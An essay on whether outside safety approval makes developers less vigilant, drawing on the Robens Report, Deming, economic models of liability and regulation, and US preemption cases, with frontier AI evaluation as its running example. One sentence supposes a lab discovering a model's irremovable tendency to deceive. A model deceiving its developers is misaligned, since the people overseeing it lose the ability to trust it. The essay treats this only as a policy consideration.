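# Does external safety sign-off crowd out developers' own vigilance?

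## What outside approval could do to a developer's own care

Before a new medicine, aircraft or nuclear plant comes into use, somebody outside the company that made it usually has to agree that it is safe enough. An external sign-off is an outside decision that a developer may release a product or that the product meets a standard. It exists to catch dangers that the developer has missed or would rather ignore, but it may also change the developer's own vigilance, which is the effort it spends on finding, reporting and fixing hazards. The outside check crowds out vigilance if it causes the developer to spend less effort on this, and crowds it in if it causes the developer to spend more. The worry about crowding out is much older than AI. A British committee under Lord Robens put it forcefully in a 1972 report on safety at work, which Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public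 hearing*, reproduced in full for a parliamentary committee in Queensland. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming made a related case against factories' dependence on inspectors.

In AI, the worry could arise when a lab has nearly finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An outside institute has tested whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon and has found nothing alarming. The lab's own safety team asks for two more weeks because it suspects that the model behaves differently on long tasks with software tools, which the institute had no time to test. The delay would cost money and might let a competitor release first.

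The managers may think that a clean result makes a serious fault less likely, so two more weeks are worth less than before. That reasoning is sound for what the institute tested, but it did not test long tasks. The managers may also assume that the institute would have found anything serious, which is a guess about somebody else's work. Or they may expect the result to protect the lab in court whatever happens. An observer who knew only that the lab released on schedule could not tell which of these reasons the managers had.

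### Four kinds of outside check

The influence of a clean result on managers depends partly on the outside body's powers. Where approval is binding, a regulator can keep the product off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over the riskiest medical devices, and a British company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor. Private certification comes from a company or standards body, which the maker usually pays. Selling without a certificate may be legal, but customers and insurers can insist on one.

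In a periodic inspection, or audit, outsiders examine a plant or organisation that is already operating, sometimes at long intervals. The Robens committee recorded that around 1970 British factory inspectors aimed to visit each factory at least once every four years, while some mines were visited every week. In other evaluations, the outsiders only report what they found and the developer alone decides whether to release, as in the example above and in much of the outside testing of AI models so far. Such an evaluation can work like a sign-off, though it isn't strictly one, because the developer may advertise the test and the public may take it for approval.

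### Effort, liability and residual risk

Critics who say that approval makes companies careless tend to conflate three questions: whether the developer becomes less vigilant, whether liability (the legal duty to pay for harm caused by its product) shifts away from the developer, and whether residual risk (the chance that a dangerous fault gets past both the developer and the outside examiner) rises. The answers can differ. A company that approval shields from lawsuits may keep testing as hard as ever, and a fully liable company may test less because it trusts the examiner.

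Safety can also improve while a developer's effort falls. *Quality Words from Dr. Deming*, an IndustryWeek podcast episode on manufacturing, cites an estimate that inspecting every item catches only 75% of the defects. Suppose that a developer and an examiner each catch 75% of dangerous faults, and that their misses are independent. The developer alone would miss 25% of the faults, and the two together would miss 6.25%. If the developer then slackened and caught only half, the two would miss 12.5%, which is still half of what the developer originally missed alone. Even if the developer caught nothing, the examiner would miss no more than 25%.

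If the examiner is weak, a small drop in the developer's own care can cancel the benefit of the review. Let e be the share of the faults the developer has missed that the examiner also misses. Together they miss more faults than the developer would have missed working alone once the developer's miss rate has grown by a factor of more than 1/e. For an examiner who catches one in five of these faults, e is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.25. A rise in the developer's miss rate from 25% to a little over 31% is then enough to cancel the benefit. An outside team with a few weeks' access to a model may well be that weak on hazards it has no time to test. If the examiner mostly repeats the developer's tests, it will mostly miss the same faults, and e will be close to 1.

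### Routes to crowding out

A developer may check its own work less carefully because it expects the examiner to catch what it misses. The IndustryWeek hosts describe this on production lines with several inspections in a row, where each inspector believes that another has caught the defect or will. One host puts it as "Quality is someone else's job now." How much less carefully the developer checks depends on what it believes about the examiner, and false beliefs about what the examiner covered are the most harmful. The lab in the example could hardly rely on the institute for long tasks if its managers knew that the institute had not tried any.

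Approval could also reduce a developer's care by lowering its liability, even if its engineers think the examiner is incompetent. Some legal systems have a regulatory compliance defence, which lets a company defeat or weaken a claim for harm by showing that it met official requirements. A developer with that defence saves less money by finding a fault.

Developers may also shift their effort toward whatever the examiner measures. They can then spend more on safety overall while searching less for other hazards. The Robens committee heard of a laundry where a factory inspector had pointed out a defective spin-dryer. The owner moved the machine to a self-service launderette he also owned, which was outside the inspector's remit because it had no employees. The dryer seriously injured two children there.

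When several parties share responsibility for safety, each may feel less bound to act, even without any firm belief about what the others have done. An outside examiner adds one more party. The Robens committee saw this problem inside companies, and warned that when the law requires a firm to appoint a safety officer, other people there can act as though their own responsibilities had shrunk. The committee also had the impression that responsibility for safety was often clear only up to somewhere in middle management and grew vague above that.

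A developer would lose skill more slowly than motive. A lab that leaves its biological-weapons testing to an institute for years has little reason to keep the people who could do it, and it may become unable to judge the institute's findings. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, warned managers that statistical ability is rare, can't be bought to specification, and grows only in a suitable organisation. If the same is true of finding hazards, a change in the law could restore a developer's motive to look for them long before it restored the ability.

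### Routes to crowding in

Needing approval can also make a developer more careful, most obviously because it fears refusal. A developer that stands to lose months of sales if the regulator refuses will want to find the faults first. The Robens committee relied on a similar motive when it proposed letting inspectors issue Prohibition Notices, which would stop the use of a machine or process unless the employer put it right in time. But this fear lasts only until the regulator grants approval. After that, the examiner needs the power to withdraw approval, and the committee found it odd that the Explosives Acts did not provide for withdrawing a factory's permanent licence. In the example, the lab already has its clean result, so this motive has largely gone.

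Having to produce evidence can teach a company about itself. Deming described a plant that recorded how many defective items each worker had made in the past month but not how many items the worker had made in total, so nobody could calculate a defect rate. An examiner who asked for that rate would have exposed the gap. An AI developer might find similar gaps if it has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But it might also hire people to write the safety case without involving its engineers.

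Outside checks may also strengthen a company's own safety staff. An engineer who wants two more weeks to run a missing test has a stronger case if she can tell her managers that a regulator will ask about it. But the Robens committee thought that no measure "imposed on industry from the outside" could raise the status of safety officers. It had heard much evidence that companies undervalued them, and British factories employed no more than about 1,500 full-time. The committee still wanted the government to have the power to require safety officers in particular industries.

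### The Robens Report

The Robens committee also criticised the whole system of workplace law. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, and half a million were injured. Nine groups of statutes were in force, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. The committee concluded that there was too much law, and that the amount of it had an "all-pervading psychological effect" because people had come to think of safety primarily as a matter of "detailed rules imposed by external agencies". It named apathy as the most important single reason for accidents, and held that apathy would last as long as people believed that ever more rules and inspectors could ensure safety. In the committee's view, the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

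Its figures show that the rules covered little of the danger. Perhaps one in six accidents of the most common kinds involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. So an employer who only complies with the rules will not prevent most accidents. The committee also considered routine inspections brief, superficial and usually unproductive.

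The committee relied on what its members had heard and seen over two years to judge whether the rules made employers less careful. The long-run statistics are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that they did. Fatal accidents in factories had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, while the law kept growing. The committee acknowledged that better medicine and technology explain part of that fall, but crowding out cannot have been strong enough to outweigh all the other influences. The committee responded that progress might have stalled, since deaths showed no clear trend within the 1960s.

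Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, relays a historian's finding that a review of the evidence six months into the inquiry already highlighted the factory inspectorate's belief that detailed law might inhibit self-help. The committee appears to have quickly dismissed the Trades Union Congress's proposal for more inspectors and higher fines. Ashton thinks it is a misreading to take the word "apathy" as blame for injured workers, as some readers did, because the committee told employers to look to their own attitudes first.

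Parliament followed the report with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes as resting on the ideal of self-regulation by industry. The committee still recommended licensing, the closest thing in its report to approval before release, for high hazards such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals and demolition work. But it warned that too much licensing might suggest that "the primary responsibility for exercising control lies with the licensing authorities".

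### Deming on inspection

In his 1971 lecture in New Delhi, Deming separated special causes of factory defects, which affect one worker or machine, from common causes, which affect everybody on the line and which only management can remove, such as unsuitable raw material, poor light or the wrong machines. He showed the results of 20 workers who did the same operation and together formed a stable process with 2% of items defective. Telling them to try harder would achieve nothing. Inspecting their output would remove some bad items, but the process would still produce 2% defective.

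Deming later made the point a rule for managers. The third item in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* is "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". The Deming Institute quotes him as writing that inspection to improve quality is "too late, ineffective, costly".

In the lecture, Deming called it demoralising for workers to receive faulty parts, because their product will be faulty however well they do their own job. A worker at a badly set machine "can only wonder if anyone cares about the product". In another passage from the Deming Institute collection, he quotes the statistician Lloyd Nelson as saying that when defects are rare, a worker feels an obligation to give her best efforts, because they are now effective. A developer may slacken because an examiner makes its care seem unnecessary, but it may also slacken because everyone around it is so sloppy that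 its care makes no difference. In the second case, a good outside check would raise vigilance.

Deming was mostly writing about factory inspectors who sort good items from bad, whereas an outside evaluator examines a single model that every user will share, and the lab can still add safeguards or hold back the release. His complaint that inspection comes too late still applies, because training has already fixed much of what a model can do by the time evaluators see it. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, still values inspection as a source of data about the process. For a lab, that would mean fixing a fault and also asking why it got through the lab's own training and testing.

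Baudin (2012) points out in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that even the car industry still does some final inspection, and tests every engine. Deming's rule for inspecting incoming parts shows when it is worth checking every item. Let p be the average share of defective items, c the cost of inspecting one item, and h the cost when a defective item gets through. If the process is stable, the cheapest policy is to inspect nothing when p is below c/h and everything when p is above it. Take the 2% defect rate again, with inspection at $1 an item. If a missed defect costs $20, c/h is 5% and it is cheaper to inspect nothing, but at $1,000 c/h falls to 0.1% and it is cheaper to inspect every item. For harms as large as those people fear from frontier models, the same reasoning favours checking every release. But the rule assumes that p is fixed, whereas crowding out means that p rises because somebody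 is inspecting.

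## Economic models of a second safety check

Most economic models of safety assume that a developer adds care until a little more would cost more than it saves. They leave out habit, pride and the vague feeling that someone else is responsible. But with a model, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the examiner's skill while liability stays the same, which is rarely possible with real companies.

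### A worked example

In an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a product has a dangerous fault with probability 0.2. If there is a fault, the developer finds it with probability e. The search costs 20e², so each further increase in e costs more than the last. The developer fixes any fault it finds, and a fault that reaches the public costs it 100 in damages and lost business.

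Working alone, the developer minimises

20e² + 0.2 × (1 − e) × 100.

The developer raises e until its marginal cost, 40e, equals its marginal saving, 20, which happens at e = 0.5. The residual risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If an examiner catches half of the faults the developer misses, and the developer can fix those for free, a missed fault has only a 50% chance of reaching the public. A unit of e then saves 10 instead of 20, so the developer cuts e to 0.25. Residual risk still falls, to 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.075. It would have fallen to 0.05 if the developer had not cut e, so crowding out cancels half of the improvement.

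Suppose next that the sign-off also shields the developer from the whole loss of 100. Searching now saves the developer nothing, so e drops to 0 and residual risk returns to 0.10, the same as with no examiner. If the examiner catches only a fifth of the faults, the risk rises to 0.16, worse than with no examiner. The shield causes nearly all of this harm, since without it the developer would choose e = 0.4 under the same weak examiner and the risk would be 0.096.

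So far, the developer has lost nothing when the examiner catches a fault. If it instead loses F, through delay, repeated tests and embarrassment, and the examiner catches half of the faults, the developer's expected loss from each fault it misses is the average of F and 100. It then works harder than it did alone only if F exceeds 100. At F = 150 it picks e = 0.625, and residual risk falls to 0.0375. A more skilful examiner would not lower the threshold of 100, because a weighted average of F and 100 exceeds 100 only when F does. A full shield raises the threshold to 200 if the examiner catches half of the faults, or 500 if the examiner catches a fifth, because the developer then loses only when the examiner catches a fault.

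| Situation | Developer's chance of finding the fault (e) | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examiner | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Examiner catches half | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Examiner catches half, full liability shield | 0 | 0.10 |
| Examiner catches a fifth | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| Examiner catches a fifth, full liability shield | 0 | 0.16 |
| Examiner catches half, getting caught costs 150 | 0.625 | 0.0375 |

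For an AI lab, F could be large if a bad finding delays a release for months, or close to zero if the evaluators report the problem privately and the lab patches it the same afternoon.

These numbers favor the examiner because the developer alone catches only half of the faults. Suppose instead that a released fault costs the developer 150. Working alone, the developer then picks e = 0.75, and the residual risk is 0.05. Adding an examiner who catches half of the remaining faults lowers e to 0.375 and raises the risk to 0.0625, even without any shield. The examiner would have to catch more than two-thirds of the remaining faults to reduce the risk. A mediocre second check is therefore most dangerous when the developer was already careful, because a careful developer has a lot of effort to withdraw and leaves few faults for anyone else to catch.

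Whether society loses from this depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for. The developer's total cost, for searching and expected losses, falls from 18.75 to about 12.2. If a fault does only 150 of harm, all of which the developer pays, society also gains, at least before paying the examiner. But if a fault does 1,000 of harm and the developer still pays only 150, expected harm rises by 12.5 while the developer saves about 8.4 on searching, so society is worse off.

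### Companies that can't pay for the harm

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell gives two reasons why a developer may pay less than the public loses. Victims may never sue, for instance because they can't trace an illness to its source. Or the company may be judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability deters it less. Shavell points out that even a large firm can be judgment-proof if it is capable of enough harm.

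In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

If a developer has $2 billion in assets, could do $50 billion of harm, and has a 50% chance of being sued, it will take care as if the harm were $1 billion. The developer can lose at most its $2 billion, so a $50 billion disaster is no worse for it than a $2 billion one.

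A regulator who imposes a standard of care doesn't depend on lawsuits or on the company's assets. In the model, however, companies know how much harm they could do, while the regulator knows only the spread of harms across the industry. The regulator therefore sets one standard, suited to a company of average risk. As a result, companies that could do little harm spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

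When companies face both liability and regulation, each takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Less dangerous companies only meet the standard, while more dangerous ones exceed it. Because liability makes the more dangerous companies take extra care, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, which saves the others money. If lawsuits are so rare or companies' assets so small that liability leads no company to exceed the standard, the standard should be as high as it would be under regulation alone. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone is best.

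This model has no crowding out, because a standard forces the company to do its own work, whereas the examiner in the worked example does some of that work for it. But the model does show that a regulatory compliance defence, which protects companies from lawsuits if they meet the standard, would do harm. Every company would do only what the standard requires, and the ones that cut back would be those that had exceeded it, which are the most dangerous. The harm would be worse if the regulator had set a low standard because it expected liability to make companies take further care.

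Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something general about the danger that companies don't. If companies underestimate how bad an accident would be, fear of lawsuits will not make them careful enough. The regulator can correct for this by setting a standard. A government institute with classified knowledge about weapons might be in that position when it tests an AI model. A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), adds administrative cost to the other factors, which are knowledge, the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit.

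The published version of the model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), started a long line of research. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) gave the same advice in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, but based it on a different weakness of liability, uncertainty. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. A company that can't tell how much care a court will require may take too much or too little, and a safety standard sets a minimum for companies that would risk taking too little. Kolstad and colleagues also recommend a lower standard than they would if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, found that the argument needs an additional, mild assumption, which they supplied.

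### When a safe harbor is efficient

Liability and regulation may work well together, but the best formal case for letting approval cancel liability concerns useful products that companies would otherwise be afraid to sell. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, work out when it is efficient to offer a safe harbor, which is a statutory promise of reduced liability for companies that meet stated conditions.

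In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, each company knows whether it is safe or unsafe. A precaution is worth its cost for an unsafe company but useless for a safe one. After an accident, the court can see whether the company took the precaution, but it sometimes mistakes a safe company for an unsafe one and makes it pay damages. Fear of that mistake keeps some safe companies out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer prove that this creates no need for a regulator if companies earn everything that their products are worth to society, because courts can then bring about the right levels of precaution and market entry by making companies pay for all the harm they do. A regulator is needed when the product is worth more to society than to its maker and the government can't pay a subsidy to make up the difference.

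A regulator can then help by sorting companies in advance and lowering the damages for those it judges safe, provided it sorts them accurately enough. If the product's benefit to society exceeds the expected harm from an unsafe company that takes no precautions, the efficient policy is complete immunity. Otherwise, some liability should remain. For example, if the benefit is 100, approval should end liability when a careless unsafe company would do 60 of expected harm, but only reduce it when the expected harm would be 150. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that vaccines and drugs may meet the condition for complete immunity but that airliner maintenance does not.

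In the model, every unsafe company that the regulator has cleared by mistake skips the precaution, whether it has full immunity or faces reduced damages. The reduced damages are too low to make the precaution worthwhile, and only keep some of these companies from operating. Schwartzstein and Shleifer accept this loss of precaution in order to get more safe companies into the market. They also sketch an alternative in which the regulator's findings become known only at the trial. More unsafe companies then take precautions, since none of them knows in advance that it has been cleared, but safe companies face higher expected damages and fewer of them may enter.

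Their test gives little support to immunity for a frontier model that could do catastrophic harm if developed carelessly, however useful the model is. They also set aside the judgment-proof problem and assume that a court can set damages as high as it likes.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a company tests its product before launch, and everyone continues to learn about it afterwards. Left alone, the company would launch at once and never withdraw the product. They find immunity from liability justified only where a good product greatly benefits people other than its maker, because without immunity the company would give up on promising products too early. Where those benefits are small, liability helps stop companies from continuing to test a doubtful product in the hope of approval.

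They also compare liability with a regulator's power to order a product off the market. The two affect a company differently before launch, even if both lead to withdrawal at the same moment. A company that could face a withdrawal order wants to delay the bad news that would trigger it. If evidence costs little to gather, the company therefore gathers more before launching than it would under liability, so the power to withdraw approval can crowd in testing before approval.

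The strictness of the approval matters too. De Chiara and Manna (2022), in *Corruption and the case for safe-harbor regulation*, contrast strict approval, which a company gets only if an official has conclusive evidence that the product is safe, with lenient approval, which it gets unless there is conclusive evidence of danger. They find that immunity from fines can make sense under strict approval when many officials are corrupt, because bribes already take so much of the profit that fines would discourage companies from innovating at all. In their numerical illustration, this holds when at most two-thirds of officials are honest. Under lenient approval, they find that the highest possible fine is always best, since dangerous products get through. An AI evaluation that reports only that evaluators found nothing alarming is closer to lenient approval.

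### When the developer has to look for the hazard

Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that a company knows from the start whether it is unsafe. Much of a frontier developer's task is to find this out, so their model can't show whether approval makes the developer investigate less thoroughly.

*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) focuses on a company's search for evidence about its product's risk. The company starts with a hunch about that risk and can pay to learn more before deciding whether to launch. It pays a penalty only if the product does damage, and a cap keeps the penalty below the harm. With no penalty, the company launches immediately without investigating, like the fully shielded developer in the worked example. If the penalty is always set at the cap, the company investigates but launches on weaker evidence than would be best for society.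 This holds as long as the ratio of the harm to the product's social benefit is greater than the ratio of the cap to the company's profit.

Poggi and Strulovici then let the penalty depend on how good the company's evidence was when it launched. A penalty that shrinks as the evidence gets stronger can lead a company to investigate more than any fixed penalty can. Like a safe harbor, this scheme offers the company lower liability, but the company can't earn it by leaving the work to an examiner. The scheme requires the regulator to see, after an accident, what the company knew at launch.

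In the worked example, penalising the developer for faults that others find makes it search harder. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, describe a situation in which penalties make a company search less. In their model, the company can't easily change the product once it knows about a harm, and its findings become public. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale, and may fine the company for a known harm or ban the product.

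Figueroa and colleagues conclude that rules which are efficient once a product is on sale stop companies from investigating its harm beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will leave a product of unknown harm on the market, so investigating can only lead to a fine for the company. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban a product whose harm remains unknown. Evidence could prevent the ban, but the fines that make the regulator behave efficiently are high enough to take the whole profit, so the company still has no reason to investigate. To get companies to investigate, Figueroa and colleagues suggest banning products whose harm is still unknown after a limited investigation, and treating a company leniently if it brings the evidence itself.

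The disagreement stems from whether a developer can fix the hazards it finds. An AI lab that finds its model helping with weapons can often retrain the model or add safeguards, which makes the lab much like the developer in the worked example. If the lab finds a tendency to deceive that nobody knows how to remove, the discovery mostly creates problems for it, and heavy penalties for known hazards might discourage it from looking.

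### Free riding between two checkers

An examiner can also make less effort. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian analysed systems that several parties share, where each bears the burden of its own effort to keep the system reliable. He distinguished systems whose reliability depends on the total effort, on the highest individual effort, or on the lowest, as when a flood comes in at the lowest point of a wall.

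If safety depends on the parties' total effort, and each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do nothing. If safety depends on the lowest effort, no party gains by doing more than the least motivated one, but none can rely on the others to make up for doing less. A developer and an examiner who look for the same faults are close to the total-effort case, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other. If each covers hazards that the other can't test, and any one hazard could cause a disaster, good work by the examiner makes the developer's own work more valuable. Crowding out should therefore be weaker when the two divide the hazards between them, provided that each knows which hazards it is responsible for.

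Varian showed that in the total-effort case, reliability is never higher, and may be lower, when one party moves first than when both move at once. The first mover can commit to doing little and leave the other to make up for it. AI developers move first when they sell a general-purpose model to other companies, which then adapt it.

### The backfiring result

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study an upstream developer that brings a model to some level of safety and a downstream firm that adapts it and may make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them.

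A numerical example shows how a safety floor can do harm. Suppose the upstream developer provides safety u at a cost of u², and the downstream firm raises it to a final level s at a cost of (s − u)². The two companies split revenue of 2s equally, so the upstream developer earns s − u² and the downstream firm earns s − (s − u)².

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further safety would cost more than it brings in. The upstream developer knows this and chooses u = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each earns 0.75.

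Now the regulator requires a final safety of at least 0.9 from the downstream firm, which is less than the market already delivers. The floor changes what happens if the upstream developer does nothing. Without it, final safety would drop to 0.5 and the developer would earn 0.5. With it, the downstream firm has to reach 0.9 by itself. That costs the firm 0.81 and leaves a profit of 0.09, which is still better than quitting. The upstream developer then earns 0.9 for no effort, more than the 0.75 it had before, so it stops working on safety and the final level falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

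With these numbers and the equal split held fixed, any floor between 0.75 and 1 lowers final safety. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, because the upstream developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. A floor above 1 raises final safety, but the downstream firm bears most of the burden. At 1.2, the upstream developer contributes only about 0.1 and the downstream firm earns nothing.

Laufer and colleagues prove that with cost curves of this shape, some floor below the unregulated level of safety backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the upstream developer gets the larger share. They also used a computer to solve nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies could invest in both performance and safety. In those versions, floors backfired when they were just below the safety level the companies would have reached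 anyway and applied mostly to the downstream company.

The proposed remedy is to regulate both companies. In the example, a floor of 0.6 for the upstream developer and 1.2 for the final product raises final safety to 1.2 and each company's profit to 0.84. Both companies would have liked to agree on these levels without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep its word. A floor for the upstream developer alone lowers final safety in this example only if it is so high that the developer quits, because otherwise the downstream firm still adds its 0.5. Most pre-deployment evaluation (testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release) examines the upstream model. The backfiring result is therefore more of a warning about rules that cover only the applications other companies build on that model.

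### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar chain and finds that a weak safety floor has no effect. One provider invests in the safety of a language model, then bargains separately with several competing firms over the fee each will pay for access. Each firm then adds its own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and the provider gains from safety because a safer model earns it a higher fee.

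In this model, a floor at or below the safety level downstream firms would choose anyway leaves everyone's investment unchanged. A higher floor raises final safety and never lowers the provider's investment, though a very strict one can make firms give up the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ from earlier ones because Laufer and colleagues assume simple quadratic costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly.

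Two of these differences matter most, and either would be enough on its own. One is how the downstream firm responds when the upstream developer does less safety work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm adds a fixed amount of safety, so final safety drops, and the resulting loss of revenue keeps the upstream developer working. The floor makes that drop smaller. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms aim for a fixed total and make up whatever the provider doesn't do, because each extra unit of safety training costs them the same. Final safety therefore doesn't drop, so there is no drop for a weak floor to reduce.

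The other difference is who pays for the work that the upstream developer leaves undone. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer gets a share of revenue, regardless of what the downstream firm spends to earn it. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains over its fee after it has invested, and what each firm will pay depends on its gain after its own spending on safety, so a provider that pushes work onto its customers collects less from them. Under that arrangement, even with Laufer and colleagues' cost curves, a weak floor wouldn't give the provider a reason to slacken, because the floor would shrink the gains to bargain over only if the provider slackened.

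When the provider in Tsoy's model invests more in safety, the downstream firms reduce their own contribution to effective safety by the same amount until they contribute nothing, although total safety never falls. The provider may invest less than the industry as a whole would like, because bargaining leaves it only part of the value it creates. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks, and assumes perfect enforcement.

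Contracts between AI companies probably include both kinds. A developer that charges everyone the same published price per token doesn't earn less from a customer who has to do more safety work, unless that customer buys less or leaves. This pricing is closer to Laufer and colleagues' fixed share. A large contract negotiated with a customer who has already tested the model is closer to Tsoy's bargaining. A regulator setting a minimum safety standard for applications would benefit from first finding out how upstream developers get paid.

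## Whether approval protects a company in court

In the economic models, approval does the most harm when it also frees the developer from paying for the damage its product causes. American law seldom does this. Injured people usually sue under state law, much of which judges have built up case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises that law in its Restatements. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product counts as defective if its design or warnings break a safety statute or regulation. If they comply, the jury may treat that as evidence in the maker's favour but can still find the product defective.

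The broken rule must concern the harm that happened. Someone hurt when a machine tips over does not help their case by showing that its wiring was illegal.

Complying with an official safety standard helps a company in court less than violating one hurts it, because courts treat these standards as minimums. A regulator writes one rule for a whole industry and may not revisit it for years, while the maker hears about accidents as they happen. If compliance were a complete defense, a maker that discovered a danger the rule had missed could keep quiet about it without being held liable.

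The Restatement's commentary lets courts vary the weight they give compliance. A court may treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the specific point in dispute and came from a thorough, expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if somebody misled the agency or withheld necessary information from it. By the same logic, the AI lab in the opening example could cite the institute's clean result in a lawsuit about biological weapons, but the result would hardly help in one about long tasks, which the institute never tested.

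### Devices with premarket approval

The big exceptions come from preemption, in which US federal law displaces state law, including state claims for damages. The leading case on approved products is the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). In 1996, a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's diseased coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

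The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's strict process for allowing a medical device onto the market. The maker submits its studies and full specifications, and the agency takes an average of 1,200 hours to review each application. After approval, the maker needs permission for changes that affect safety. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that a verdict against Medtronic would be such a requirement, because New York would in effect be demanding a different catheter from the one the agency had approved.

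According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the 8–1 decision blocks claims of strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness), breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacture, labelling or sale, wherever they would impose requirements beyond the federal ones. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking the agency's rules, but that doesn't help someone whose device met every rule and still failed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had only wanted to stop states from running their own approval systems, as California did. The law was passed after a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, had led to more than 500 lawsuits, and Ginsburg saw no sign that Congress had meant to end such suits.

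For devices, this protection depends on how thoroughly the agency reviewed the product. Most devices don't get it, because they reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a lighter review in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005, the agency cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Supreme Court had already allowed claims over cleared devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because a 510(k) review examines equivalence rather than safety.

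### Prescription drugs

Drug makers lost a similar argument at the Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In 2000, a physician assistant treating Diana Levine for a migraine injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The approved label warned of gangrene and amputation, but not specifically about IV push, and a Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

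Wyeth applied to update that label in 1981, and the agency didn't approve the application until 1998. During that time, the agency suggested new wording on arterial injection, and Wyeth submitted a version of it in 1988, but in 1996 the agency told Wyeth to keep the old text. The trial judge found that neither the company nor the agency had given more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and IV drip. Levine showed that at least 20 earlier injections of Phenergan had ended in amputation, and that Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967.

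The Supreme Court ruled for Levine six to three. Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs. Drug makers may also strengthen a warning at once and ask for approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under federal drug law "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Federal law would have protected Wyeth only if there were clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court added that a drug maker seeking this protection must have fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning.

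Unlike brand-name manufacturers, makers of generic drugs can't strengthen a warning label themselves, because they must copy the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that this blocks failure-to-warn claims against them. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or the generic version.

However, a maker isn't always liable for failing to give a warning it was free to give. Makers of devices with premarket approval may also strengthen warnings before the agency agrees, but in *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005) a federal appeals court held that, under a preemption clause, a state can't require what federal law only permits.

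### Michigan's shield

A state can also bar claims under its own law. In 1995, Michigan went further than any other state and made drug companies immune from product liability if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug and its label. The law had exceptions for companies that bribed officials or withheld information that would have led the agency to refuse approval.

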